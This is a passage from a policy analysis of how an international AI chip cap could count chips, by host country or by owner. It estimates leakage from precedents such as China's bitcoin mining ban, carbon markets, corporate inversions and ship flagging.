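That growth continued after Singapore reopened. Malaysia now leads a Southeast Asian data center pipeline of 6 gigawatts, according to Stan's *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (2026). A cap on AI chips might likewise create foreign hubs that outlast the agreement, because the power lines, trained staff and friendly officials would still be there.

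Countries outside the agreement have no treaty cap, but their power grids and voters may still limit construction, and Johor is beginning to face such limits. *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that data centers could take about 40 percent of the state's electricity by 2035. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that residents protested against a data center complex in Johor in 2026, the first such protests in the country.

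### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's ban was more abrupt than Singapore's pause. On May 21, 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised a crackdown on bitcoin mining. By June 18, the four provinces that hosted about 90 percent of the country's mining had all issued orders against it. The ban applied to every miner on Chinese soil and covered existing machines as well as new ones.

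Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the effect with data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools could see each connected miner's internet address. The table gives each country's share of the world's hashrate. The 2026 column comes from Philpot, who works for a mining services company and uses a different data source.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
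|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

Some of this shift had begun before the ban. Rauchs (2021) reported in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share fell from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, while the US share rose from 4.1 to 16.8 percent.

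The jump in the US share between April and August 2021 also came mostly from the shrinking world total. If China's 46 percent had vanished and nobody else had added a machine, the US share would have risen from 16.8 to about 31 percent. It actually rose to 35.4 percent. Shares alone therefore make the early migration look much larger than it was.

Totals are a better guide. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) reports that the world's hashrate dropped 38 percent in June 2021 and that miners made up part of the loss in July and August. By late December, about six months after the drop, the total had almost returned to its level before the ban, although some of the new machines would have arrived anyway. The US hashrate rose from 26 exahashes per second in June to 43 in August and 71 the following January.

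George and colleagues estimated how much of the mining moved because of the ban. They compared electricity use in mining and non-mining areas of both countries, before and after May 2021, so that trends common to all areas would cancel out. Monthly use fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each of the four Chinese mining provinces and rose by 419 in each of five American mining states. The leakage rate is then:

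(5 × 419) / (4 × 1,692) ≈ 31%

The estimate based on electricity from fossil fuels instead was 37 percent. Customs records support the idea that machines moved. China's exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose 30 percent relative to similar electronics, and most of the increase went to the United States. US imports of mining machines rose 58 percent, also relative to similar electronics.

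The figure of about one third depends on the method. When George and colleagues studied each country separately, they found that the four Chinese provinces used 4,679 gigawatt-hours less a month and the five American states used 2,078 more, or 44 percent of the Chinese drop. Neither calculation includes Kazakhstan or Russia, although the study found no significant rise in electricity use in mining countries other than the United States.

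The hashrate recovered fully, which is consistent with leakage of about a third. Bitcoin mining was growing fast, so without the ban the hashrate would have kept climbing through 2021. Miners also replaced old machines with newer ones that make more guesses per unit of electricity.

#### The mining that stayed

The apparent exodus of miners from China was larger than the real one, because many never left. Reported hashrate in China went from zero in August 2021 to 30 exahashes per second in September, or 22.3 percent of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thought it unlikely that anyone could find or build hidden sites on that scale within a month. It thought many miners had probably kept working through the summer, using foreign proxy servers to disguise their location, and then grown confident enough to use Chinese ones. In August, Ireland and Germany each appeared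 to host more than 4 percent of the world's mining, although Rauchs knew of little or no evidence of growing activity in either country.

Underground miners relied on small, scattered sites and on electricity from outside the public grid. Sichuan was the only one of the four provinces where George and colleagues found no fall in electricity use. They suggest that its many small dams gave miners a hidden source of power, and that the provincial government was slower to enforce the ban.

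Covert mining in China has lasted for five years. Philpot puts the country's share of the world's hashrate at 12.2 percent in mid-2026. The Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) had put it at 14.1 percent for the last quarter of 2025. Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025) cites an estimate of 15 to 20 percent that another firm, CryptoQuant, made in late 2025. It also relays a Reuters report that miners were taking advantage of cheap power and a data center boom in some provinces. China's share has fallen since January 2022, but its hashrate has nearly tripled, from about 40 exahashes per second to 115, partly because machines have improved.

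Under host counting, a company could also hide chips at home instead of moving them abroad. A large training cluster would be hard to hide because it needs hundreds of megawatts in one place and is visible from space. Chips that answer customers' requests would be easier to hide, since a company could spread them over many ordinary buildings. A national total based on declared locations would then understate how many chips members had, and an observer might blame non-members for growth that took place in member countries.

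### Carbon markets and the relocation that models predicted

Research on carbon markets gives less reason to worry about relocation. The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, works like host counting, since a German company needs permits for a steelworks in Bavaria but not for one in Turkey. Economists therefore expected some production to leave the EU.

In the modeling studies that Chen and colleagues combined, predicted leakage averaged 27 percent and ranged from −8 to 90 percent. A negative figure means emissions also fell outside the market, for example because cleaner technology spread. The average is close to what George and colleagues measured for bitcoin mining.

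Studies of what companies did have mostly found much less. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates of how carbon markets affected trade in goods and found an effect that was close to zero and not statistically significant. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, used company reports from 2007 to 2014 to track where multinationals produced their emissions. According to Chen and colleagues, they found no significant evidence that companies had shifted emissions out of the EU. A 2015 review by the German research institute Öko-Institut reported a consensus that no leakage had yet occurred.

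Free permits are an important part of the explanation. Most of the European studies cover years in which the EU gave them generously to vulnerable industries. An EU plant that closed generally lost its free permits, which gave its owner a reason to stay. The EU also issued more permits than its plants needed, which held the price down. Energy was a small part of most companies' costs, and many could pass the extra expense on to their customers. Recession and changes in demand affected trade more than the permits did.

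Low carbon prices may do less to limit leakage than people often assume. Chen and colleagues found almost no relation between the carbon price and predicted leakage. In China's pilot carbon markets, companies moved investment elsewhere within about three years, even though the price averaged only $5 per ton.

The observed effects are clearest in new investment. Chen and colleagues examined 25 estimates from four studies and found a statistically significant shift of investment away from regulated areas. The European evidence is mixed. Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* describes a study of confidential central bank records, which found that the vast majority of German companies had not increased their investment outside the EU because of the carbon market. Chen and colleagues report that where European companies did respond, the effect was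 stronger in industries that trade heavily and in those that can relocate easily or need less capital. Many studies of leakage looked at trade or at existing operations, so they would have missed a company that kept its old factory and built the next one abroad.

Electricity is another partial exception. California and a group of northeastern states cap emissions from power plants, but utilities there can import power from neighboring states over existing lines. One model predicted 45 percent leakage for California. Across studies of actual generation, Chen and colleagues found a small but statistically significant rise in coal power outside the capped states. The estimated effect on other power plants was larger but too uncertain to establish. AI computing is similar in one respect, since customers receive it over a cable and need not care where it is produced.

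### Which case AI chips resemble

AI chips are more like mining machines than steelworks. A steelworks is fixed in place, and its product is heavy. Servers, the largest part of an AI data center's cost, are small and expensive for their weight, so a company can ship them to any country that has a building ready.

George and colleagues argue that AI data centers are harder to relocate in the short term than bitcoin mining farms, because they need advanced cooling and fiber-optic connections, but easier to relocate than traditional heavy industry. Miners often keep their machines in shipping containers, and before the ban many carried them between provinces each year to follow cheap hydropower. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 percent during the 2020 rainy season. George and colleagues add that cloud companies can send work to a different data center without moving any hardware.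 Under host counting, a company could therefore start using foreign capacity immediately and order more later.

The incentive to move would also be larger than in the European carbon market. In the worked example, the shadow price equals 40 percent of a chip's ordinary cost, whereas carbon permits added little to most companies' costs. Free permits would do little to keep newcomers at home, because a fixed national cap leaves few permits to give them.

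Electricity is the main reason to expect AI chips to move more slowly than miners did. The ban removed an average load of about 9.3 gigawatts from the Chinese provinces and added about 2.9 gigawatts in the five American states over the following two years. The United States could supply the added load because it had established mining sites and old coal plants that could run longer each day. Under an AI agreement, the United States would presumably be a member with a cap, and companies would have to find that much power in smaller countries. They would also need steadier power than miners do, because miners can switch off when electricity runs short, and an industry executive quoted by Philpot says AI data centers cannot yet do this.

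If a cap froze the world's AI chips at their level at the end of 2025, then after a year of normal growth companies would want roughly another 20 to 30 million H100-equivalents. Southeast Asia's entire 6-gigawatt data center pipeline could hold only about 5.5 million of them at 1.1 kilowatts each, or around a fifth to a quarter of that demand. It could hold more if companies used newer chips, which need less power for the same work. But developers will need years to finish the pipeline, and they intend part of it for ordinary cloud computing.

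Leakage under host counting would therefore probably be small in the first year, because installed chips would stay where they were and companies would be waiting for power abroad. Over the next two to four years it could reach about a third, the share George and colleagues found for bitcoin. Most of it would probably come from new orders, as in the carbon studies of investment. This estimate assumes that at least one non-member has several gigawatts of spare power and that members keep selling it chips. If companies prepared sites during the negotiations, the delay would be shorter.

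## Counting by owner: changing who owns the chips

Under owner counting, a US company's chips still count toward the American total if it ships them to Malaysia, but not if it transfers ownership to a foreign company. At the worked example's shadow price of $4,000, transferring a campus with the computing power of 100,000 H100s to a company from a non-member country could save up to $400 million a year, before the cost of the transfer.

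Transferring ownership of chips requires no new building or power line, so it avoids the delays that would slow relocation under host counting. A running cluster can change owners as soon as the lawyers and lenders agree, and old chips can be transferred as well as new ones.

The chips can stay in Texas, and the foreign buyer can install more there too, because location doesn't affect the count. Counting by owner would therefore tend to leave data centers where companies would have built them without a cap, but more of the owners would be foreign on paper.

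### What makes a company American

The simplest test of a company's nationality is its place of incorporation. Inspectors could check it in a public register, but a company can set up a subsidiary in another country for a small fee.

A headquarters test looks at where the senior managers work, and it can give a different answer from an incorporation test. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017), the engineering company McDermott International moved its tax residence from Texas to Panama in 1983 but kept its headquarters in Houston. It would therefore count as Panamanian under an incorporation test but American under a headquarters test.

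An ultimate-parent test traces shareholdings up to the company at the top of the group. This assigns each subsidiary to its parent but doesn't determine the parent's nationality, so the test has to be combined with one of the other tests. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips combines it with a headquarters test, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

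A majority test assigns a company to the country whose companies or citizens hold more than half of its shares. This works well for a joint venture with two or three partners, but badly for a large listed company, whose shares belong to millions of people and funds in many countries.

Effective control is the broadest test. It depends on who can appoint the board, veto the budget or decide what the company buys. It would cover a partner that owns 49 percent but runs everything. However, inspectors would have to read private contracts, and two governments could interpret the same contract differently.

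### Ways to take chips off an account

Suppose a US company has no headroom on the American account. It wants 100,000 H100-equivalents to count elsewhere while it keeps using them. The table shows its options if the new owner is based in a non-member country.

| Arrangement | Who holds title | Who controls the chips | Tests that would still count them as American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign subsidiary | The subsidiary | The US parent | Ultimate parent, majority share, effective control |
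| Joint venture, 49% American | The joint venture | Often the US partner, by contract | Effective control |
| Sale and lease back | A foreign leasing company | The US company | Only a control test applied to the chips themselves |
| Spin-off | A new foreign company | The new company, under a long contract with the old one | A majority test applied to the new company's shareholders |
| Foreign parent for the whole group | The same companies as before | The same managers as before | Headquarters, if the managers stay, or a majority test applied to shareholders |
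| Renting from a foreign cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company runs them, and the US customer chooses the programs | None |

The cheapest way for a US company to change who owns the chips is to set up a subsidiary in the non-member country and lend it the money to buy them. The group's finances and management stay the same. Counting chips by the owner's ultimate parent company would close this loophole.

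To form a joint venture, the US company finds a foreign investor willing to take 51 percent. The venture borrows most of the purchase price, buys the chips and hires the US company to run them. If it borrows 80 percent of the price, the investor pays 51 percent of the rest, or about a tenth of the total. Lawyers and lenders already know how to arrange such deals. Epoch AI notes that outside investors will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data center, and that such investors often hold their stakes through a joint venture or a company set up for a single project.

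In a sale and leaseback, the US company sells its chips to a foreign leasing company and rents them back for the rest of their working lives. Financing is probably the largest cost. On the earlier estimates, the servers for one H100-equivalent cost about $24,000, so if the leasing company paid five percentage points more interest than the US company, the lease would cost at most about $1,200 more a year. That leaves up to $2,800 of the $4,000 saving for the two companies to share after fees and taxes.

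A test based on who controls a company would miss this deal, because the leasing company is independent. It would have to cover control of the chips themselves. International accounting standards offer a model. They generally require a company that leases equipment for more than a year to record the right to use it as its own asset.

A US company can use a spin-off to give up ownership of its chips without selling them to an outside buyer. It puts the chips in a new foreign company and gives that company's shares to its own shareholders. The same people then own both companies, but neither company owns the other, so the old parent is no longer the ultimate parent. *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (Marples and Gravelle, 2021) reports that Sara Lee, an American food company, spun off its coffee business, DE Master Blenders 1753, which became Dutch.

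The largest change is to give the whole group a foreign parent. Every chip the group owns, including those in Texas, would then immediately stop counting toward the American total.

### The US 50 percent rule

The United States added a majority-ownership test to its export controls in September 2025. Its Entity List names foreign companies that need a license to receive many American goods. Before the change, the restrictions on a listed company covered its branches but not a legally separate subsidiary, unless officials listed the subsidiary as well. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2025), listed companies could keep creating new foreign companies, and officials had to keep adding them to the list.

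The new rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies held at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. The rule adds their stakes together, so it applies to a firm in which one listed company owns 35 percent and another owns 15 percent. It also applies to any company in which that firm holds half the shares. The listed companies' combined economic stake in this second company is only 25 percent, but the restrictions still apply to it, while they would not apply to a company in which the listed companies directly owned 49 percent.

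Officials tried to limit the use of 49 percent stakes. Sellers have to investigate further when a listed company holds a large minority stake or shares board members with the buyer. If a seller knows that a listed company owns part of the buyer but not how much, it must determine the share, apply for a license or find an exemption.

A chip cap could not copy the export rule exactly. If an American and a Malaysian company each owned half of a joint venture, a threshold of "at least 50 percent" would count its chips twice. The export rule handles several listed owners by applying the strictest set of restrictions, but a count by country has to assign each chip to one country or divide it between them. Dividing chips by shareholding would also reduce the benefit of keeping a stake at 49 percent. If an American company held 49 percent of a venture with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 49,000 would count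 toward the US total instead of none, though the other 51,000 would still be left out.

#### Retaliation and suspension

Ten days after the rule took effect, China announced export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) presented them as a response to both the US rule and the risk of goods being diverted, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). Elsewhere, the ministry called its controls "normal actions" but complained that the US rule affected thousands of Chinese companies. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) uses the same ownership threshold as the US rule, in principle barring exports to restricted users and to subsidiaries in which they hold 50 percent or more.

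The US soon suspended its rule for one year, and China suspended its new controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists both suspensions. In a television interview quoted by Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described them as an exchange. The US suspension began on November 10, 2025, six weeks after the rule took effect, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

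The rule is still suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027. China extended its own pause to the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Unless Washington extends the suspension again, the rule will return in January.

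China was objecting to a rule that another country had imposed on Chinese companies. Members of a chip agreement would have less reason to retaliate, because they would have accepted its definition of an owner in advance. Non-members might still object if the agreement counted companies they regard as their own toward another country's cap. The episode also shows that a government can quickly trade away a definition that exists only in its own regulations, so negotiators who wanted the definition to last would have to write it into the agreement.

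Six weeks was too short to show whether companies would rearrange their shareholdings to stay below 50 percent. American tax law provides decades of evidence on that question.

### Companies that changed nationality to cut tax

In a corporate inversion, a US company merges with a foreign one and becomes foreign for tax purposes, while its old shareholders keep more than half of the combined company. Until 2018, the United States taxed American companies on their worldwide profits but generally taxed foreign companies only on what they earned there. The Congressional Budget Office studied companies that inverted between 1994 and 2014 and were profitable before and after. On average, their tax expense fell from 29 percent of earnings in the year before the inversion to 18 percent in the year after.

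Early inversions required little more than paperwork. A US company created a subsidiary in a place such as Bermuda, and the subsidiary then acquired the company. The shareholders, managers and factories stayed the same. In 2004 Congress made the tax treatment depend on what percentage of the new company the old shareholders held. The last column of the table follows from those percentages.

| Old shareholders' stake | Treatment under the 2004 law | Size of foreign partner needed, relative to the US company |
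|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Still taxed as American | None |
| 60% to just under 80% | Foreign, but with less relief from taxes on moving assets out | More than 25% |
| Under 60% | Foreign, and outside the anti-inversion rules | More than 67% |

The law ended most moves to tax havens, but inversions resumed in 2005 by other means. One was an exception for companies with substantial business in their new home country. For a time, officials accepted 10 percent of worldwide activity as substantial. The insurer Aon and two oil drilling companies used this exception to move to the United Kingdom. The Treasury raised the figure to 25 percent in 2012, and Marples and Gravelle report that this effectively stopped companies from using the exception.

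Other companies merged with a foreign partner just large enough to bring their own shareholders' stake in the combined company under 80 percent. Eaton, an American manufacturer, combined with Cooper, a smaller company incorporated in Ireland. Eaton's shareholders expected to hold 73 percent of the new Irish company, and Eaton forecast tax benefits of $165 million in 2016.

Ten companies with combined assets of about $300 billion announced plans to invert in the first nine months of 2014. That September, the Treasury made it harder to meet the ownership thresholds, and only four of the ten completed their plans. Foreign companies bought three of the other six, which had a similar effect on their taxes. Many later deals aimed to stay below the 60 percent ownership threshold. One was a merger between the drug companies Pfizer and Allergan, which Pfizer abandoned after further regulations in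 April 2016.

The regulations probably had a large effect. Acquisitions of US businesses by companies based in Ireland, a popular destination for inversions, fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $7 billion in 2017. Most of the drop came before Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent in December 2017.

Ownership thresholds therefore changed companies' behavior, but officials had to revise them repeatedly as companies found new ways around them. The US Treasury could often revise them by regulation. A chip agreement would need a body with similar power, because companies could rearrange their ownership much faster than governments could amend a treaty.

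Inversions were also rare. The Congressional Budget Office counted 60 in the 33 years to 2015. The nine drug companies among them held only about 3 percent of their industry's assets. A company that inverted could expose its shareholders to capital gains tax, lose government contracts and attract bad publicity. The pharmacy chain Walgreens kept its American tax residence in 2014 partly because of public pressure. An AI company with military customers would have even more to lose. The US government can also block a foreign takeover on national security grounds.

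But a cap could fail even if only a few US owners became foreign. The five largest each hold, on average, about 14 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks. If one of them became foreign, the US share by owner would fall by more than China's entire share.

Owner counting differs from the tax case in two ways. An inverted company still paid US tax on its American profits, but a company that changed nationality under owner counting would remove all its chips from the American count, even those in the United States. The US government would also have less reason to object. It loses revenue when a company inverts, but when chips leave its count, it gains room for more and can keep the data center, the jobs and the users. Other members would have more reason than the United States to challenge the transfer.

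### Ships under foreign flags

Changes of nationality are far more common in shipping, where they cost less. A ship has the nationality of the country whose flag it flies, and some countries let foreign owners register ships with few conditions. Critics call these countries' flags "flags of convenience". UN trade statistics from recent years show that more than 40 percent of the world's merchant tonnage is registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, although companies based there own almost none of it. Greek companies own about a sixth of world tonnage, but less than 3 percent of world tonnage sails under the Greek flag.

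Greece would thus count as a minor shipping nation under a cap on tonnage by flag, but would rank at or near the top under a cap by owner. To rank countries by owner, the UN's statisticians identify the company that ultimately benefits from each ship, rather than relying on the registered owner. Their work suggests that an ultimate-parent test can identify the real owner even when a great deal of paperwork obscures it.

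Chips should be easier to trace than ships. Thousands of companies own ships, many of them private, while a few companies buy most AI chips from manufacturers that know their customers. But the shipping figures do not show how owners would respond to a cap, because no flag country limits tonnage. Owners choose flags for lower taxes, lower fees and looser rules on crews. The figures also describe ships that change registration but keep the same real owner, whereas if a foreign cloud company buys chips and rents them to an American customer, the real owner is foreign.

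### Renting from a foreign cloud company

Renting matters most because no definition of an owner covers the renter. The foreign cloud company chooses the chips, pays for them and bears the risk of owning them. The American company is only a customer, so inspectors who traced the ownership perfectly would still count the chips as foreign-owned.

OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their computing power. OpenAI's roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have counted as American mainly because its cloud suppliers are American. If OpenAI rented the next 1.7 million from a non-member country's cloud company, under much the same kind of contract, none of them would count toward the American cap.

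Switching to a foreign supplier would be cheapest for developers that already rent. By the earlier rough estimates, an H100-equivalent costs about $9,500 a year to own and about $15,000 to rent. With a $4,000 permit, a company that owns its chips would pay $13,500, still less than the rent. A developer that rents from an American cloud company could pay up to $19,000 if the supplier passed on the full price of the permit. A foreign supplier could charge $17,000 and split the saving with its customer. These numbers reflect today's chip shortage, but the order of the costs should stay the same as long as cloud companies charge much more than their own costs.

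Companies that own large fleets of chips also rent. Meta has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller AI cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, so two contracts can separate a chip's owner from its user. Ownership may become more common among developers, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. A binding owner count would discourage such purchases.

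Chinese companies have rented chips to get around limits on what they can buy. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. When Tan wrote in May 2026, US law allowed such rentals even inside the United States. The November 2026 rule now requires licenses for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

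These cases show that companies will rent chips when they cannot buy them, but not how many would rent under a cap. Tan points out that INF Tech's cluster was far too small to train a new leading model. The export controls also restricted shipments to China, so the chips had to be abroad. If chips were counted by owner, a foreign owner could put its chips next to its American customers.

A long rental can give a customer most of the benefits of ownership. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's computing power under contracts of five to seven years, which may be as long as the chips stay useful. A rule based on lease accounting would miss some of these deals, because a contract for a set amount of computing, on whatever machines the provider chooses, generally does not count as a lease. Only a rule based on who uses the computing power would reliably assign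 it to the customer's country.

Customers who rent foreign-owned chips give up some security, because the cloud company's staff run the machines and its home government might order it to cut off a customer or hand over data. A developer might therefore keep its most secret training on American-owned chips and rent foreign-owned ones to answer ordinary requests, which would still free permits for training.

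To gain from owner counting, a country would need trusted courts, access to finance and favorable company law, but not cheap electricity, because the chips could run in Texas or anywhere else. Small financial centers could therefore do what Johor would do under host counting. If the agreement defined an owner's nationality by its headquarters, these centers would also have to attract real managers and staff.

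Chip supply and money would be the main limits on this business. A new cloud company would need tens of billions of dollars for each gigawatt, although a long contract with a large developer would help it borrow. It would also need manufacturers in member countries to keep selling it chips. If they did, and if the agreement did not cover leases and rentals, leakage could grow faster under owner counting than under host counting, because companies would not have to wait for power in a new country. No one has tested this with AI chips. The rarity of inversions suggests that few large companies would change their own nationality, and they would have little need to as long as they could rent chips.

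## Allies or home: where governments would want chips built

A company moves or sells chips to avoid paying for permits, while its government cares about how much computing power its companies can use and which other governments could get access to the machines. A government that has reached its cap might therefore welcome a data center in an allied country or try to prevent it, depending on which country's cap the chips would count toward.

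### Filling an ally's headroom

Suppose an agreement counts chips by host. A country has a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents, but its companies want 13 million. Its three allies in the agreement each have a cap of 2 million and only 0.5 million chips installed, so each has room for 1.5 million more. The home country's companies can put their other 3 million chips in the allied countries without breaking any cap. The table gives the totals in millions.

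| | Cap | Chips hosted before | Chips hosted after | Headroom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three allies together | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 16 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 1.5 |

Under host counting, the home country's companies end up with all 13 million chips, as if their country had no cap. Under owner counting, the extra 3 million would put the home country over its cap wherever they were located. Unused room under the allies' caps would help only if allied companies owned the chips.

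Now suppose a rival country has the same cap of 10 million chips, and its companies also want 13 million. Its one ally has a cap of 2 million and 1.5 million chips already installed, so the rival's companies can place only 0.5 million abroad. Although the two countries agreed to equal caps, the home country's companies have 13 million chips and the rival's have 10.5 million. Each additional ally the home country brought into the agreement on the same terms could add room for another 1.5 million chips, so the rival would have reason to fight over the caps of small countries with no AI industry.

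The total of 14.5 million is still below the 16 million that everyone accepted, which would reassure someone worried about the amount of computing power in the world. But the rival is worried about who controls it, and the home country's companies would still decide what runs on their chips abroad. Their government would also keep some legal reach. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China have both passed laws that compel their companies to provide data wherever they store it.

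The United States would probably start with more potential hosts than China. In data that Richardson and colleagues collected on projects outside the United States, American companies accounted for all the investment value linked to a known operator in 26 countries, and Chinese companies did in 8. The Chinese projects were concentrated in Africa and South Asia. These country counts are a poor measure of computing power, and public information on Chinese projects is incomplete.

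How negotiators set the caps could matter more than the number of allies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024. The United States, its main allies and India together generated nearly three times as much as the United States alone. If caps were based on electricity generation, China's cap would be far larger than the American one, and the United States would need most of the unused room under its partners' caps to catch up. If caps instead matched the chips already installed, the allies would have no unused room to offer. A rival with few countries to host its chips might insist on that baseline, or on a single cap for the whole alliance.

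Using the headroom also requires buildings and electricity. At 1.1 kilowatts each, the 3 million chips in the example need 3.3 gigawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They also find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. Much of the allied headroom might therefore go unused for the first few years.

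### What an ally could charge under host counting

An ally that accepts a million foreign chips under host counting has a million fewer places for its own companies. If the three allies shared the 3 million chips equally, each would have 1 million places left for local use, twice what it needed at the start. But if local demand grew 2.5-fold in a year, about as fast as world sales of computing power have been growing, local companies in each country would want 1.25 million places. The government would then have to turn away some local companies or make foreign ones leave.

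An allied government could charge companies for places to put their chips. In the earlier worked example, a new chip placed abroad saves its owner $2,500 a year, so a company would pay up to that much for a place in an allied country. One ally acting alone might struggle to get that much, because the other two have exactly enough headroom for all 3 million chips. But if two allies agreed on a price, companies could avoid paying it only by putting half the chips in the third country and giving up the rest. At the full $2,500, the 3 million places would bring in $7.5 billion a year.

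Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a group of hosts to OPEC, the oil producers' organization. In their view, a country with even a single-digit share of the world's computing power would have leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. Host counting would strengthen such a group because the caps would limit how much competing hosts could offer.

Rationing is another option, and a 2025 deal between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) suggests how it might work. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, media reports put the UAE's allowance at the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. One fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. This limit came from US export policy, and the United States had a strong bargaining position because it controlled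 the supply of chips. An ally in a treaty would be entitled to its allowance and might keep more than a fifth for itself.

An ally could also refuse foreign chips to save room for its own AI industry. Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, doubts that most countries now building up computing power are on track to make good use of it. If he is right, a government that refused might leave places empty that foreign companies would have paid for. But a government that accepts can't easily change its mind, since a foreign company will want a contract for at least as long as its chips last, and local companies could badly need places in three years that look surplus today. Short contracts would protect the ally but bring in lower fees.

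### Hosting under owner counting

Under owner counting, hosting foreign chips uses none of an ally's allowance. Each ally in the example could host all 3 million foreign chips, if the owner's country had enough allowance to cover them, and still install 2 million of its own. Hosting would be limited only by land, electricity and public tolerance.

Many governments already compete for data centers. India offers operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save a 100-megawatt data center more than half a billion dollars. The United Kingdom has promised cheaper electricity and faster grid connections in special zones. Counting chips by owner would give governments no reason to stop offering these incentives, but counting by host would once their caps began to bind, because they would be paying foreign companies to use up their limited chip allowance.

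Hosts get construction work, some permanent jobs and tax revenue. They also get bargaining power over companies that have already spent billions on a site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host government can tax the operator, require it to work with local partners and encourage it to share knowledge.

Some hosts may want protection as well. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* mentions speculation that the Gulf states committed to American AI partly to win Washington's support for their security after oil. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that the United States could take on new commitments to defend foreign sites if they became hard to replace.

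#### If a host seized the chips

Counting chips by owner would let a country host far more computing power than its own cap allows. Suppose the home country stays within its cap by keeping 7 million chips at home and 3 million in one ally. The ally's own companies have another 0.5 million, so the ally hosts 3.5 million chips even though its cap is 2 million. If the ally's government seized the foreign chips in a crisis, it would control seven times as much computing power as its own companies had owned before.

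Host counting would limit how many chips a government could seize. An ally that obeyed the agreement would never have more than 2 million chips on its territory, so it would not exceed its cap even if it seized every foreign chip there. A rival that feared a sudden breakout by one of the home country's allies might prefer host counting for this reason, even though it lets the home country use the unused part of those allies' caps.

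Just Security suggests that if AI became important enough, Gulf governments might freeze payments, turn back to Chinese partners or "even try to seize control of the chips." The campus that G42 and its American partners planned in Abu Dhabi could eventually hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. But neither Just Security nor Brookings cites a case in which a government seized an AI data center, so the risk is an inference from what governments would gain.

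A government that seized a data center would have to run it without the owner's staff and depend on foreign suppliers for replacement hardware. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a host country does not automatically control the models that companies train there. The US government could also stop further chip exports. These are strong deterrents for a government that wants an AI industry for decades, but they are weaker in an emergency, when a few months of extra computing power might seem worth the lost trade.

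Hosts also have milder options under either counting rule, such as the higher taxes and power rationing that Kazakhstan imposed on bitcoin miners. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns data center investors about such rule changes. Brookings says that even close allies' surveillance and data laws don't always match American interests.

Some governments have proposed special legal zones to reassure chip owners. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes Emirati and Saudi plans for "digital embassies," in which a foreign government or company could keep its data and systems under its own country's law. Such a zone would settle which court hears a dispute, but it would not stop the host government from seizing the chips by force.

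Inspectors could at least report a seizure quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let private owners keep large data centers where they are, as long as the parties could monitor them. According to its commentary, intelligence services could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. To find smaller ones, inspectors would need help from local authorities, who could demand sales records or interview technicians. Under owner counting, a host would have less reason to help, because any foreign-owned chips it found would not count toward its own total.

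### When chips come home

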